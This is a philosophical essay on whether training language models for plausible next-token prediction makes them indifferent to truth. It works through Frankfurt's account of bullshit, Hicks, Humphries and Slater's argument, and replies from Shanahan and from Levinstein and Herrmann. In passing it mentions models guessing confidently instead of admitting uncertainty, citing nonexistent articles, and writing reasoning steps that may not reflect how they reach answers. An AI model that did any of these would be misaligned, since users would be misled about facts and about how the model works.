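# Does Training a Language Model for Plausible Text Make It Indifferent to Truth?

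## How language models are trained and what indifference to truth means

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text, and it is the central component of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Engineers make one by training a network to predict, trillions of times over, how existing pieces of writing continue. Truth is not part of this training objective, and some philosophers conclude that the finished models are indifferent to truth as well. *ChatGPT is bullshit* (Hicks, Humphries and Slater 2024) argues for this conclusion, using the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's technical term for speech that is indifferent to truth. Critics reply that how a system was produced doesn't settle what it cares about. Natural selection favoured whatever helped people's ancestors to reproduce, yet people care about many things that have nothing to do with reproducing.

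Who is right depends partly on what training does to a network and partly on what "indifferent to truth" could mean when the speaker is not a person.

### Next-token prediction and the loss

Language models handle text as tokens, which are whole words or chunks of words (Lambert 2026, *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*). The network takes a run of tokens and returns a probability for every token that might come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin 2026) gives an example simplified to a vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the probabilities are 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". To generate text, a program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the phrase and runs the network again. Question answering works the same way. After a question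 about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, "Charles" should be very probable, and once "Charles" has been added, "Darwin" should be too.

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model performs this prediction task on an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical survey, puts the corpus for Meta's LLaMa-3 models at about 15 trillion tokens. Nobody has to label the text, because the right answer at each position is the token that appears there. A prediction is therefore right if it matches the document. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is Virginia Woolf", the matching answer is also true. If a page credited the book to someone else, the right answer for that page would be the other person's name.

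A number called the cross-entropy loss measures how badly each prediction went. For a single position it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next:

loss = −log p(actual next token)

Suppose the text reads "The capital of France is" and the next token is "Paris". If one model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.5, the first model's loss is 0.105 and the second's is 0.693, more than six times as large. These losses use natural logarithms, which *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 20* (2025) lists for a range of values. A probability of 0.01 would give a loss of 4.605, and a probability of 1 would give a loss of zero.

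Now suppose that the same words come from a comic novel in which a confused character goes on to say "Lyon". The first model has a probability of at most 0.1 left for "Lyon", so its loss is at least 2.303. The second has up to 0.5 left, so its loss could be as low as 0.693. On this page the model with more confidence in the true answer does worse, because the loss depends on the probability given to the token that appears, not on which city is the capital. The training objective, the quantity that training adjusts a network to improve, is in this case a plausibility objective, which rewards text for being likely and contains no separate term for being true. It is harder to work out the effect of such an objective over a whole corpus, in which most pages that mention the capital of France get it right.

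### What the loss does to the network

A network's weights are billions of adjustable numbers that determine how it turns input into output. After each batch of text, a procedure called backpropagation calculates, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the average loss, and how steeply. Gradient descent then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Repeated over the corpus, these steps strengthen whatever internal arrangements improve prediction, whether that means a memory for stock phrases or an encoding of European geography.

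Training uses the loss to change the network's weights, but the network need not contain the loss or use it. In the code of nanoGPT, a small public implementation that *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) reproduces in part, the program computes a loss only if someone supplies the true next tokens. In ordinary use no one does, so the network produces text with fixed weights and no loss is computed. *Models don't get reward*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, makes the same point about reinforcement learning, in which training raises a reward instead of lowering a loss. It compares the process to breeding from the dogs that sit on command. The eventual dog sits, though no dog ever got a biscuit. The comparison is loose, since gradient descent adjusts one network step by step instead of selecting among many, but the point also applies to the loss.

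A network may be able to represent its own training objective. Training corpora contain plenty of writing about language models, so a network may well encode facts about how engineers train such systems, and it might even come to act on those facts. Establishing this would require evidence about the particular network, beyond the fact that it was trained with a certain loss.

### Post-training

A base model, which is a network that has only been pretrained, makes a poor assistant. In their chapter on post-training, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe an early GPT model that was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. It returned another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. That output is useless as an answer but quite reasonable as a continuation, because lists of similar exercises are common.

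Developers therefore train the network further. In instruction tuning, they keep the next-token loss but switch to examples of instructions paired with good responses. In preference training, people compare two responses to the same prompt, and training makes the preferred kind more probable. The best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a second model to predict people's judgments, then trains the network to produce responses that this model scores highly. The course slides *Post-training* (Mueller and Gao, 2026) list another common method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct.

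Lin (2026) stresses in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that these stages change the same weights that hold the network's knowledge and skills. They are not a filter added on top of the base model. A chatbot in use has therefore been trained on a sequence of objectives, starting with next-token prediction, and anyone who argues from "the" training objective has to specify which one they mean.

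### Frankfurt's liar and bullshitter

Frankfurt's 1986 essay *On Bullshit* centers on a contrast between the liar and the bullshitter, who both pretend to be telling the truth. According to Frankfurt, a liar must think he knows what is true and must shape his falsehood around it. The bullshitter doesn't use the truth as a guide, even to avoid it. Frankfurt illustrates the closely related vice of humbug with a Fourth of July orator who goes on about the divine inspiration of the Founding Fathers. The orator wants the crowd to think he is a patriot, not to deceive them about American history, and what he says about the Founders serves that purpose whether or not it is true. Frankfurt considers this "indifference to how things really are" the essence of bullshit proper.

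Bullshit can therefore be true. A speaker who is indifferent to truth may be right by chance, and an honest speaker may be mistaken, so a chatbot's error count alone cannot establish whether it is indifferent to truth.

Frankfurt also compares bullshit to a counterfeit, which may be a perfect copy and is defective only in how it was made. The comparison concerns the speaker's motive while making a statement, not the speaker's schooling. For a language model, the corresponding event is the production of a particular answer, which happens after training has finished, so the comparison doesn't justify judging a model by its training.

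Indifference to truth is also only part of what Frankfurt means by bullshit. His bullshitter pretends to be trying to report the facts. Friends in a bull session try out opinions that nobody will hold them to. Their talk is not tied to the truth, but Frankfurt does not count it as bullshit because they are not pretending that it is. Proof that a model was indifferent to truth would thus leave open whether it was a bullshitter. Indifference may not even be essential to bullshit, since critics of Frankfurt have described bullshitters who take great care to say only true things. The argument from training still has to show that models are indifferent to truth, whether or not they count as bullshitters.

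### What could be indifferent

People mean different things when they call language models indifferent to truth. *The Polite Liar* (2025) locates the indifference in the objective, describing RLHF as a reward landscape "where truth carries no gradient". Checking such a claim requires examining the formula and the data. The claim is correct for the pretraining loss in the sense that no term represents truth. It is more doubtful for preference training, because a rater may choose a response for its accuracy, and *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) holds that such training can give a model tasks that include tracking the truth. In either case, "indifferent" is a figure of speech, since a formula can't care about truth or plausibility.

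A claim about the trained network itself requires evidence about what its internal states represent and which of those states govern its output. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) makes such a claim. It treats AI systems as agents capable of bullshit in Frankfurt's full sense and proposes a "Bullshit Index" to measure their indifference. Evidence about the network may still not settle whether anything it represents or does counts as concern for truth. Lin advises keeping words such as "belief" and "desire" for carefully specified functional roles, which is a sensible precaution but leaves open whether a network could fill such a role.

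The persona is the character whose manner and apparent beliefs the text expresses. Developers shape it in post-training and through a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes whatever the user types. Jurafsky and Martin quote from the system prompt for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which includes the statement that Claude "cares about people's well-being". That statement helps to set up a character, but it is poor evidence about the network that produces the character's lines. The persona and the network can differ in either direction. If a user asks a model for the patter of a used-car salesman who will say anything, the persona is a bullshitter by stipulation, though writing him well may require the network to encode which of his claims are false. Conversely, a persona that professes devotion to accuracy can cite articles that do not exist.

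The last candidate is the company. In *ChatGPT is bullshit*, a 2024 Language Log post on the article by Hicks and his colleagues, Mark Liberman suggested that chatbots are best seen as "Frankfurtian bullshit by proxy", but he did not say whose proxy. One commenter answered that the models have no motives while their sellers do, "mostly to make money", and that sellers who misrepresent their products are liars, not bullshitters. Companies at least have purposes in a familiar sense, and their documents and handling of known errors are evidence of those purposes. Lin cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline liable for its chatbot's misinformation and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot could bear separate responsibility. The ruling was about who must answer for a false statement, not about what the network represented when it produced one. A company that cared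 a great deal about accuracy might still pretrain on a loss without a term for truth, since nobody has a truth label for each of 15 trillion tokens.

### A test for truth-sensitivity

Frankfurt says that for most people, the fact that a statement is false is some reason not to make it. For someone who loves lying it is a reason to make it, and for the bullshitter it is no reason either way. This suggests that we can look for indifference in a speaker's output by changing whether a claim is true, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the speaker still makes it.

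Output is truth-sensitive if it would change when the truth of a claim changed but its apparent plausibility did not. Plausibility is the most important thing to hold constant because, as Frankfurt grants, the bullshitter watches the facts insofar as they bear on "getting away with what he says". A car dealer who does not care how many owners a car has had will still avoid saying "one owner" if the papers on the seat list five. Exposing him requires varying the number of owners while leaving the buyer nothing to check. An honest dealer who knows the history will then say different things in the two cases, and so will a liar, but the bullshitter will say the same thing in both. Since the liar passes, the test does not measure honesty.

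Arithmetic offers a simple way to test whether a language model responds to truth or only to plausibility. The product of 7,413 and 286 is 2,120,118, but 2,130,118 looks just as plausible to a reader who does not work it out. A model that reliably favours the right number over many such pairs is responding to something besides how the answer looks. The tester can also change the correct answer by altering a digit in the question. The tester cannot change the facts of history or geography, and so has to compare many true and false claims that sound equally likely, or add a new fact to a document and ask about it.

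"Apparent plausibility" has to mean how likely a claim sounds to a reader who judges it by familiarity and style. It can't mean the probabilities the network assigns, because the network's output comes from those probabilities. Holding them fixed would hold the output fixed, so every model would fail by definition.

Even then, a failure could reflect either ignorance or indifference. An honest dealer who has never seen the car's papers will also say the same thing whether it had one owner or five. A speaker is indifferent, rather than ignorant, if they had the truth available and let it make no difference to what they said. Checking this in a network means looking for truth-tracking, or internal states that vary with whether a claim is true and not only with how familiar it sounds. But ignorance does not fully excuse a speaker. Frankfurt thinks that bullshit is unavoidable when circumstances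 require people to talk about things they know nothing about, and chatbots are constantly in that position.

Passing the test shows that a model's output depends on the truth across the range of claims tested, but not that the model cares about truth. A thermometer, which nobody thinks cares about the temperature, would pass a similar test because its reading changes with the temperature, however plausible the old reading was.

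## The argument from the training objective to indifference

Hicks, Humphries and Slater published "ChatGPT is bullshit" in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology* in June 2024. They objected to the common use of "hallucinations" for a chatbot's false statements, because the word suggests that the chatbot is trying to perceive the world and sometimes fails. They argued that ChatGPT perceives nothing and that the same process produces its true and false statements. They wanted to replace "hallucination" with "bullshit", which required showing that ChatGPT is indifferent to truth.

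### Soft and hard bullshit

Hicks and his colleagues separate two features of Frankfurt's bullshitter, his indifference to truth and his pretence of reporting the facts. They define bullshit as any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to its truth, and call it hard if the speaker also intends to mislead the audience about his aims and soft if he doesn't. A student who writes about a book he hasn't read, hoping to pass for someone who has, produces hard bullshit. Their example of soft bullshit is the Marlboro advertisement that presents smokers as being as brave as cowboys. Frankfurt counted advertising among the clearest cases of bullshit, yet the advertisers were hardly pretending to believe their message, and nobody expected them to.

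Soft bullshit is much easier to attribute to ChatGPT than hard bullshit because it requires only indifference to truth. Hard bullshit requires an intention, and philosophers disagree about whether a language model can have any. Hicks and his colleagues are therefore "quite certain" that ChatGPT is a soft bullshitter but say only that it may be a hard one. They base the weaker claim on ChatGPT's function, which they say is to imitate human speech and so to pass for a speaker with beliefs and an agenda. To argue from this function to something like an intention, they compare training to artificial selection and appeal to Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the practice of predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and wants.

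"ChatGPT is bullshit" also calls ChatGPT a "bullshit machine" because people use it to bullshit. A student who hands in a generated essay doesn't care whether it is true, only whether it looks like the work of someone who did the reading. That is a fair criticism of the student, but it would apply equally if he had copied the essay from a reliable encyclopedia, so it doesn't show that ChatGPT itself is indifferent to truth.

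### The argument by cases

The argument for soft bullshit takes up only a few sentences of the article. With the unstated steps filled in, it runs as follows:

1. Either ChatGPT has intentions or it has none.
2. If it has none, it does not intend to convey truths.
3. If it has intentions, they are the ones its designers built it to have.
4. Its designers built it to produce convincing text, not true text.
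5. So if it has intentions, it does not intend to convey truths.
6. So, with or without intentions, it does not intend to convey truths.
7. Anything that produces statements without intending to convey truths is indifferent to their truth.
8. So ChatGPT is indifferent to the truth of its statements, and they are at least soft bullshit.

If ChatGPT has no intentions, then it trivially doesn't intend to convey truths, so it is a soft bullshitter however it was trained. If networks in general have no intentions, even one trained only on accurate truth labels for every sentence on the web would be a soft bullshitter. So would the speaking clock, which announces the time in well-formed sentences and is almost never wrong. This argument doesn't depend on the plausibility objective, so the disputed inference from what training rewarded to what the system cares about matters only if ChatGPT does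 have intentions.

Hicks and his colleagues notice part of the difficulty. A rock can't care about anything, they say, and it would be absurd to call rocks bullshitters. They answer that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces text and looks as if it performs speech acts of its own accord. They add that its function is to convince readers, and that its design makes it good for bullshitting in a way that pens and dictionaries are not. A speaking clock also produces sentences, but its function is to tell the time, so ChatGPT differs from it in having the function of convincing people. This makes the argument depend on design at a point where it seemed not to. One could accept that and define soft bullshit as the output of a machine that has no concern for truth and whose makers built it to sound as if it had. The definition is coherent, but it concerns what the machine is for, and we learn nothing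 from it about the inside of the network beyond what we assumed when we supposed that it had no intentions.

If ChatGPT does have intentions, the argument depends on whether they match its design and whether its designers built it to convince. The argument also has a smaller gap, because a speaker who doesn't intend to convey the truth isn't necessarily indifferent to it. Liars, for example, are not. Hicks and his colleagues close this gap by adding that ChatGPT cares no more about hiding the truth than about conveying it.

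A speaker who wants to be accurate as a means to something else is harder to rule out. A barrister's job is to persuade, but if she finds that judges check what she tells them, she may make it a rule to get the facts right. She then intends to convey truths, though not for their own sake. Frankfurt might still call her a bullshitter if she dropped the rule whenever nobody could check. Whether she would drop it depends on her habits, which we can't infer from her job description. Similarly, a system with the overall aim of convincing people might have a settled subordinate aim of being accurate, at least on some subjects, and we would have to examine the system to find out.

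Hicks and his colleagues consider the objection that a model trained to produce likely text will often produce true text. If people are more accurate than chance, they say, true sentences will be more likely than false ones, so the model will be more accurate than chance too. They reply that human bullshitters can also be more accurate than chance without caring about the truth, because good bullshit usually contains some truth to make it convincing.

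This is a good answer to anyone who infers concern for truth from a high score, but it isn't evidence that ChatGPT is indifferent. A network that repeated whatever most people write could get the same score on an ordinary quiz as one that kept track of the facts. The article also claims that where ChatGPT tracks truth, it does so "indirectly, and incidentally". "Indirectly" is fair, since the network learned about the world from text. Truth is also incidental to the training objective, but tracking it can still be central to how the trained network meets that objective.

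### Likely, human-like and convincing

Hicks and his colleagues variously describe ChatGPT's goal as estimating which word is likely to come next, producing human-like text, giving a normal-seeming response, and being convincing. They move between these descriptions as if they were equivalent. But likely text, human-like text and convincing text are different targets, and the pretraining loss rewards only likelihood.

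The likeliest text is not always the most human-like. After forty lines of a server log, the likeliest continuation is another log line, of a kind that no person writes. Hicks and his colleagues point out that chatbots sound more human when the program picks at random among several likely words instead of always taking the likeliest one. They note that raising the temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, also makes falsehoods more likely. People choose the temperature after training, so the same trained network can sound more or less human.

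Still, the two are closely connected. The loss is lowest on average when the network's probabilities match how often tokens follow one another in the corpus. Text sampled from these probabilities would resemble the corpus, most of which people wrote, so "human-like" is a reasonable loose description of what pretraining tends to produce.

"Convincing" is a much less accurate description, because text has to convince somebody, and the pretraining loss involves no reader. It only compares a prediction with a document. The document may be a student's weak excuse for missing homework, a crank's letter to a physics department, or a misspelled phishing email. In each case the network gets a low loss by giving high probability to the unconvincing words the document actually contains. If it instead favored a version of the crank's letter that would persuade a physicist, its loss would be higher. So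 if a network acquires the aim its loss describes, a pretrained network aims to continue documents as they would be likely to continue. This is an odd aim, and very different from that of Frankfurt's bullshitter, who has an audience and wants to get away with something.

Preference training, which comes later, does involve a reader, and it might reward answers for being convincing or, if the raters check, for being right. An argument based on this stage would need evidence of what raters actually prefer, and Hicks and his colleagues don't make such an argument. They describe training as word prediction with feedback on whether the prediction was correct.

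"Designed to be convincing" could also refer to what the developers wanted. Wyatt, in *Output first*, a 2026 talk on the bullshit debate, quotes OpenAI's statement that it is working to make its systems more reliable, and that models hallucinate because standard training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. On that reading, false answers are a defect in the design. But if the rewards determine what the design is, OpenAI has conceded something damaging, since a person who guesses confidently to avoid admitting ignorance is close to Frankfurt's bullshitter. The concession, however, is about how training and tests score a wrong answer against "I don't know". Guessing would be rewarded even if the scoring depended entirely on truth, as it does in a multiple-choice exam with no penalty for errors.

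Other writers have inferred the opposite purpose from the same technology. In *Cut the bullshit*, Flenady and Sparrow (2025) applied Frankfurt's charge to AI systems in universities and denied that these systems could be tutors or collaborators. A rebuttal, *The intellectual bankruptcy of anti-AI academic alarmism*, accuses them of confusing human intent with the "statistical, accuracy-driven nature of generative AI". "Accuracy-driven" is as ambiguous as "convincing", because pretraining rewards accurate prediction of the next token, not accuracy about the world.

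### Bare models and what nobody designed them to do

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, the AI researcher Murray Shanahan (2022) distinguishes the "bare-bones" model, meaning the network's architecture and trained weights, from the larger system that contains it, such as a program that manages the turns of a conversation. Suppose someone gives a bare model the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and gets back "Neil Armstrong". According to Shanahan, they have really asked which words are likely to follow those words in the public body of English text. The same is true when "Twinkle twinkle" gets "little star", or when a sentence about where Frodo Baggins went after the destruction of the ring gets "the Shire". For us, Armstrong's walk is a fact about the world, Frodo's return is a fact about a novel, and the little star is barely even a fictional object, but all three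 are the same task for the model. Shanahan concludes that a bare model doesn't really know anything. Knowing that "Burundi" is a likely word after "The country to the south of Rwanda is" is different from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda.

Shanahan considers the objection that training might have produced richer mechanisms inside the network because they predict better. He replies that no such mechanism can in itself be sensitive to truth, because a bare model can't check its words against an outside reality or consult other speakers. This sets a sensible condition for belief, since we expect a believer to be able to revise a belief when the evidence changes.

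This is too strong as a claim about what a network's output can depend on. A network that had learned to multiply would favour the right product over an equally plausible wrong one, and it wouldn't need contact with the outside world to do so. Shanahan accepts something close to this about reasoning. He says that logic works the same way whatever its subject, so a model's isolation is no objection to describing it as reasoning. He also grants that a model can encode knowledge as an encyclopedia does. An encyclopedia can't check its entries and has no beliefs, but nobody thinks this makes it bullshit. Shanahan gives good reasons to use "knows" and "believes" sparingly, but those reasons don't establish the kind of indifference that Frankfurt complained about.

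Shanahan also thinks that later training makes little difference to his account. Before such training, a model might complete "Boris Frump is a", where Frump is an imaginary politician, with either high praise or a crude insult. After training on ratings that favour neutrality, it might say "a well-known politician". In his view, we are now asking the model which likely words users and raters would most approve of, and it is still a model of human language, slightly skewed. But approval is a different standard from likelihood, and if the raters approve of correct answers and can recognise them, the skew is partly towards the truth.

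Hicks and his colleagues rely on *Situating Search* (2022), in which Chirag Shah and the linguist Emily Bender criticise a proposal by Google researchers to replace lists of search results with a language model that would answer questions as an expert would. The proposal listed reasoning about arithmetic, geography and time among the problems still to solve. Shah and Bender called this a category error, because a language model is trained to predict words and nothing in its design is there to handle arithmetic or time. They wrote that when a model gets a sum right, it has merely happened to put together the relevant strings from its training data.

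The remark about design is correct for pretraining, where nobody adds a component for sums, but the design doesn't establish the remark about strings, which is a hypothesis about how the network arrives at its answers. The corpus includes pages with sums, and a network that developed a method for adding would have a lower loss on those pages than one that had only memorised examples. Experiments are needed to find out which of these a given network does. Hicks and his colleagues go further than the passage they quote, saying that language models "are not designed to represent the world at all". This may accurately describe what the engineers wrote down, but the network may still represent a good deal of the world.

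Shah and Bender's deeper reason for pessimism is their argument that text contains the form of language without its meaning, and that no system can learn what isn't in its data. On this view, a different training objective applied to the same text wouldn't help. The view is also hard to reconcile with the charge of bullshit. In a footnote, Shah and Bender say that readers supply whatever meaning a model's strings have. If so, the model hasn't stated anything, and there is no statement whose truth it could be indifferent to. Hicks and his colleagues avoid this result by treating ChatGPT's sentences as meaningful, or at least as sentences that we can talk about as if they expressed propositions, so they can use the remark about design but not the theory of meaning.

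### Restatements, and models that search and reason

Hicks, Humphries and Slater restated their case for a general audience in *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, an opinion article in Scientific American. The argument has the same structure, but the phrase "convincing humanlike text" now combines two of the targets. They mention that human trainers judge whether outputs are sensible speech, but they treat token-by-token prediction as the idea underlying everything else. They also say there is little reason to think the outputs are connected to any internal representation. This is a substantial claim about trained networks, and a description of the training procedure isn't enough to support it.

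Landes (2025), in *Learning from AI's Bullshit*, gives a purer version of the argument. He says that language models do not care about giving the right answer because they only predict likely next words, and adds, "There's nothing there to do the caring." This last remark relies instead on the model having no intentions, and it would apply to a model however it was trained.

Landes also uses an example to make the idea of indifference more exact. If a friend who always lies by understating his sleep says he slept "three hours", you can infer that he slept for longer. If he is bullshitting and picked three because it sounded low, you can infer nothing. Landes holds that lies in general, unlike bullshit, have some connection to the truth. By that standard, chatbots often aren't bullshitters. When one names the capital of Canada, its answer is evidence of what the capital is, though not proof.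 Hicks and his colleagues allow that bullshit can be right more often than chance, so they need a weaker standard than Landes's, and the statistics of a model's answers can't show whether it meets theirs.

Language-model products can now search for information. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, a newsletter report, describes daily tests from 9 to 22 February 2026 in which researchers asked GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Grok 4 and other models, all with web-search tools, about BBC News stories in six languages. *Humility and hallucinations*, an April 2026 column in the student newspaper The Bachelor, still denies that language models search for or reason about information. Taken literally, that claim no longer fits the products, but it is easier to defend if it concerns only Shanahan's bare model, which emits tokens that a surrounding program then turns into a search. Shanahan anticipated such systems.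 He wrote that if a system regularly consulted trustworthy sources and used them to keep its predictions accurate, talk of belief would become more compelling, but for the whole system and not for the model within it.

Hicks and his colleagues also applied their argument to tools. They argued that if a model is trained on a database, its text merely becomes more similar to the text in the database. If the model instead queries the database, it can write a bad query or misread the result, and it produces the query as it produces everything else, by estimating what would look right. They cited tests from 2023 in which access to the mathematical software Wolfram Alpha helped ChatGPT only moderately. In their view, a model with a database uses it to make its responses more convincing, without attempting to pass on the information in it.

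Part of this is a report on how early tools performed, which gets weaker as the tools improve. The rest is a claim about what the model does with the documents it retrieves. That claim depends on whether the model's answer follows a document that contains something true but surprising, and not much on how the model wrote its query. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs* reports that a model is more likely to answer wrongly when the document it retrieves lacks the necessary facts, as one would expect if its answers depend on the documents' contents. This doesn't show that the model would resist a false document, but a system that believed everything it read would be gullible, which is a different fault from indifference.

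In their 2024 article, Hicks and his colleagues doubted that OpenAI's plan to train models to reason step by step would completely solve the problem of accuracy. They added that the result might not be a large language model at all, but some broader form of AI. So it is unclear whether their conclusion is meant to cover the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Those steps are not much help in deciding whether it applies to them. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), the computer scientist William Merrill says that nothing guarantees that the steps are meaningful, and Pavel Izmailov, who worked on Anthropic's first reasoning models, doubts that reinforcement learning encourages models to write steps that reflect how they reach their answers. But a model's final answer might depend on the facts even if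 its account of its reasoning does not.

The developers' choice of what to reward makes a bigger difference to the argument. According to Wyatt's summary, David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan objected in 2025 that models fine-tuned for correctness appear to track truth, so calling them wholly indifferent is misleading. Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, replies that this objection and others, including Fisher's, do not fully meet Hicks and his colleagues on their own terms. But one can do so by applying their inference to a different objective. Developers can train a model on mathematics problems, rewarding it whenever an automatic check finds its answer correct. If a system's intentions are the ones its designers built it to have, then this model, if it has any, intends to answer correctly. The same inference that led Hicks and his colleagues to call ChatGPT indifferent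 to truth therefore implies that this model is concerned with truth, at least in mathematics.

A defender could reply that the model may have learned only to satisfy the checker. That is possible, but the reply relies on what the training produced instead of inferring the system's aims from its training objective. Critics who reject that inference when the objective is plausibility can't rely on it when the objective is correctness. If the model has no intentions, the automatic check and the search tool make no difference, because by steps 2 and 7 it remains a soft bullshitter however its developers trained it.

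## Whether the inference commits the genetic fallacy

Hicks and his colleagues hold that if ChatGPT has any intentions, they are the ones its designers built it to have. Critics call this a genetic fallacy because it judges a system by its origin, which doesn't settle what the system is like. But people often judge things correctly by their origins, so the critics need to explain when doing so is a mistake.

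### Judging beliefs and judging believers

The term "genetic fallacy" probably dates from the 1920s or 1930s and first meant confusing the logical structure of a scientific theory with its history (Klement 2002, *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*). In the stock example, the chemist August Kekulé dreams of a snake biting its own tail, which leads him to think that the benzene molecule is a ring, and he later confirms this by experiment. Rejecting the ring because the idea came from a dream would ignore the experiments. Most textbooks now apply the term to beliefs of any kind. *Genetic Fallacy* (2018) describes the mistake as arguing for a conclusion "based solely on origin". Klement notes that some writers have used the term more broadly, for confusing the origins of anything, not just a belief, with its nature.

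The textbook version of the genetic fallacy doesn't fit the argument about ChatGPT. Klement imagines a politician who takes a position on gun control only because a study showed that her constituents wouldn't elect her otherwise. It would be fallacious to conclude that her position is wrong, but quite reasonable to conclude that she didn't much care whether it was right. Hicks and his colleagues likewise make a claim about the speaker, not about its statements, and a speaker's history is fair evidence for such a claim.

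But after ten years of reading the research and answering hostile questions, the politician may now believe in her position firmly enough to lose an election over it. The study would still explain how she came to the position, but not why she holds it now. If Hicks and his colleagues have made a mistake, it is of this broader kind, treating a fact about how a network came to exist as if it were a fact about how it works.

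### When origin is good evidence

In *Sociobiology and the Extension of Evolutionary Theory*, the philosopher Elliott Sober separates two claims that people make when they warn against the genetic fallacy. He accepts that nobody can validly deduce whether a belief is true from how someone came to hold it, but he rejects the claim that nobody can infer it even as a probability. Suppose he decides how many people are in his classroom by drawing one of a hundred differently numbered slips from an urn, and gets 78. We can reasonably conclude that he is wrong, and that a colleague who carefully counts her own class and gets 104 is right. Only her method made the answer depend on how many people were there.

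McBrayer (2018), in *The Epistemology of Genealogies*, says that there is no such thing as a genetic fallacy. If 90% of the marbles in an urn are white, you have good reason to think that the one you draw is white before you look. In the same way, if 90% of the beliefs a source produces are true, you have good reason to think that a belief from that source is true. If the source is usually wrong, you have reason to think the belief is false, and if its beliefs are uncorrelated with the truth, knowing the source gives you no information either way. Klement's example of an uncorrelated source is the magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random and is right half the time. Sober's urn was almost certainly wrong only because it picked at random from a hundred possible answers instead of two.

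The deciding factor in these cases is whether the process depends on the facts. The pretraining loss has no term for truth, but the outcome of training can still depend on whether a network keeps track of truth. Similarly, a courier who earns a fixed sum per parcel isn't paid for knowing the streets, but her earnings depend heavily on whether she knows them.

We also have to decide which origin to look at. The online essay *The Genetic Fallacy* asks what could determine a belief's reliability if not its causes, and gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. We can't evaluate all the positions it considers, so we trust its move because we understand the code that searches through them. The code is the origin of the move. Why the programmers wrote the code is a separate matter, and we would have the same reason to trust the move if they had written it to win a bet. For a language model,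 the origin of an answer is the computation that the trained network performs, and training is the origin of that computation. The examples of the urn and the careful count justify judging an answer by the computation behind it, and by the network's training only if the training is good evidence of what the computation is like.

### Tracking the truth as a means to prediction

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) argue that two well-known criticisms of language models get this step wrong. Shanahan claims that no mechanism in a bare model can be sensitive to truth, because the model only predicts which words follow which. The second criticism comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, which introduced "stochastic parrot" for a system that stitches words together without reference to meaning. They wrote that a language model's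 text can't rest on any model of the world, partly because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener.

Levinstein and Herrmann accept that a language model estimates which words are likely to come next. But they deny that its internal mechanisms must therefore be insensitive to truth, because being able to tell truth from falsehood might be very useful for making those estimates. They compare the model to an investor who cares only about her returns. It would be a mistake to conclude from this that she has no beliefs about companies, since she needs such beliefs to decide what to buy.

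Decision theory makes the comparison more exact. In the standard theory, an agent has a probability function, which represents her beliefs, and a utility function, which represents how much she wants each outcome. She picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose, with invented figures, that a share will gain 50 dollars if a company's new drug works and lose 40 dollars if it doesn't. If p is the probability that the drug works, and the investor values each dollar equally, the expected gain from buying is

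50p − 40(1 − p)

which is positive when p is above about 0.44. The investor wants nothing but money, and the formula has no term that rewards her for being right about the drug. But she can't use it without a value for p, and over many such decisions she will make more money if her probabilities are accurate.

Levinstein and Herrmann acknowledge that accurate beliefs aren't always useful. They cite models in which an agent does better by misperceiving the payoffs of an interaction, and others in which it does better by not learning from its environment. Similarly, knowing astronomy doesn't help anyone complete "Twinkle twinkle". Levinstein and Herrmann therefore conclude that whether language models have beliefs is "largely an empirical matter". They don't claim to have found any beliefs, and in the first half of their paper they report that two existing methods of reading beliefs off a network's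 internal states fail on sentences as simple as negations.

The investor example also depends on her wanting profit before she forms any beliefs, and a critic need not grant that a language model has a comparable goal. In a footnote, Levinstein and Herrmann set aside whether a trained system pursues its training objective. Their main point doesn't require that it does, because gradient descent strengthens whatever lowers the loss. It could therefore build a truth-tracking mechanism into a network that doesn't want anything, even to predict well.

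Levinstein and Herrmann's argument has a more serious limit. It shows that a plausibility objective doesn't rule out truth-tracking, but not that a network that tracked the truth would base its answers on it. Similarly, an investor who has accurate beliefs about a company can still tell her friends anything she likes about it.

Another open question is whether the states that help a network to predict are about the world. Someone who predicts the tosses of a bent coin sees only heads and tails, but she can predict better by estimating how strongly the coin favours heads. Statisticians call such an unobserved quantity a latent variable. Levinstein and Herrmann suggest finding out which latent variables a language model uses, and then asking whether any of them can be true or false. A critic could accept that a network has useful latent variables and still deny that they amount to beliefs.

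### A strong inference and a weak one

One can draw a strong or a weak inference from a plausibility objective. The strong inference is that any system trained on it must be indifferent to truth, and the weak inference is that such a system is likely to be.

Levinstein and Herrmann's argument defeats the strong inference, because an entailment fails if its premise could be true and its conclusion false. Hicks and his colleagues seem to need the strong inference, since they give no evidence about the network that would make a probable conclusion certain. If they claimed only that a system probably has the intentions its designers built it to have, their conclusion about the case in which ChatGPT has intentions would also be only probable.

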